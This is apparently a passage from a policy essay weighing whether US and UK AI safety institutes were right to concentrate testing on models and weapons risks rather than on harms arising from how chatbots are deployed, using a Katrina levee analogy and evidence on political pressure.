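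The essay distinguishes a hazard, the possibility of future harm, from a harm that has happened. Each company can reduce the hazards in its own component without reducing total harm. The essay's example is Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. The government responded to the broken levee with a $14.5 billion flood control system, but run-down public services and other decaying infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. The essay recommends that officials start with the harm, map everything that contributes to it, and only then choose where to act.

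The example doesn't show that the levee was the wrong place to spend the money. A levee that holds protects everyone behind it, however bad their public services are, much as a model fix protects every user. The essay accepts that some changes to models help, such as those that make it harder to generate child sexual abuse material. Mapping the whole system first, as it recommends, could still show that the model, or the levee, should get most of the budget.

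The essay also argues against leaving developers and deployers in charge of assessing their own risks. It recommends that outside experts help choose where to intervene, and that governments pay for shared facilities that small deployers could use. A city benefits office can't run anything like ARIA alone, so a shared service might be the only way it would test a chatbot with claimants.

Involving outside experts is itself difficult. Serena Oduro, Alice Marwick and Charley Johnson of Data & Society and Erie Meyer of Georgetown University (2025) studied two attempts, one of them the US institute's consortium. They conclude that influence depends on relationships between researchers and officials, so it is not enough for social scientists to "translate" their findings into simpler language for policymakers, as they are often advised to do. They also recommend existing routes into government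 that many academics don't know about.

Two cases can't establish how often relationships decide the outcome, but the conclusion suggests a weakness in relying on them. If an official who understands field research leaves, or a minister changes the institute's remit, the researcher has to start again. A legal duty, such as federal agencies' duty to assess particular uses, depends less on who is in the job.

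### Pressure or priorities?

Many critics would call this record a retreat. Officials accepted in 2023 that harm depends on institutions, then spent most of their testing effort on models and weapons. British ministers excluded bias by name. The American administration ordered deletions from a voluntary framework, and political pressure reportedly kept finished research from the public. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds that the institutes took many of their methods from the companies they were testing. That is evidence of industry influence, but the companies also had most of the expertise, so the institutes may have had few other sources.

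A defender of the institutes would say they chose well, because public testing capacity is scarce. A few dozen specialists can't study every office that buys a chatbot, but they can test whether a model helps people make weapons, and governments have secret knowledge about this that no university or charity has. Laws, courts and regulators already address discrimination in housing and employment, though imperfectly. A severe risk that spreads with every copy of a model also justifies acting before release, for the reasons Anderljung and colleagues gave.

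The timing supports the defender on one point. When the institutes tested o1 in 2024, they were already concentrating on biology and cyberattacks. This was before either changed its name and while President Biden was in office, so political pressure in 2025 can't explain the choice. The American guidance on particular uses also survived the change of administration, which would be odd if the new officials had rejected the sociotechnical view altogether.

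But scarce capacity does not explain everything. Removing a phrase from a voluntary framework does not free up any testers, and publishing the results of a finished exercise takes very little work. If the reports about the red-teaming study are right, politics better explains the decision not to publish it. The defence also depends on some other public body examining the harms the institutes set aside. A housing regulator can investigate a wrongful refusal after someone complains, but it may have neither the staff nor the legal power to test the chatbot with claimants beforehand.
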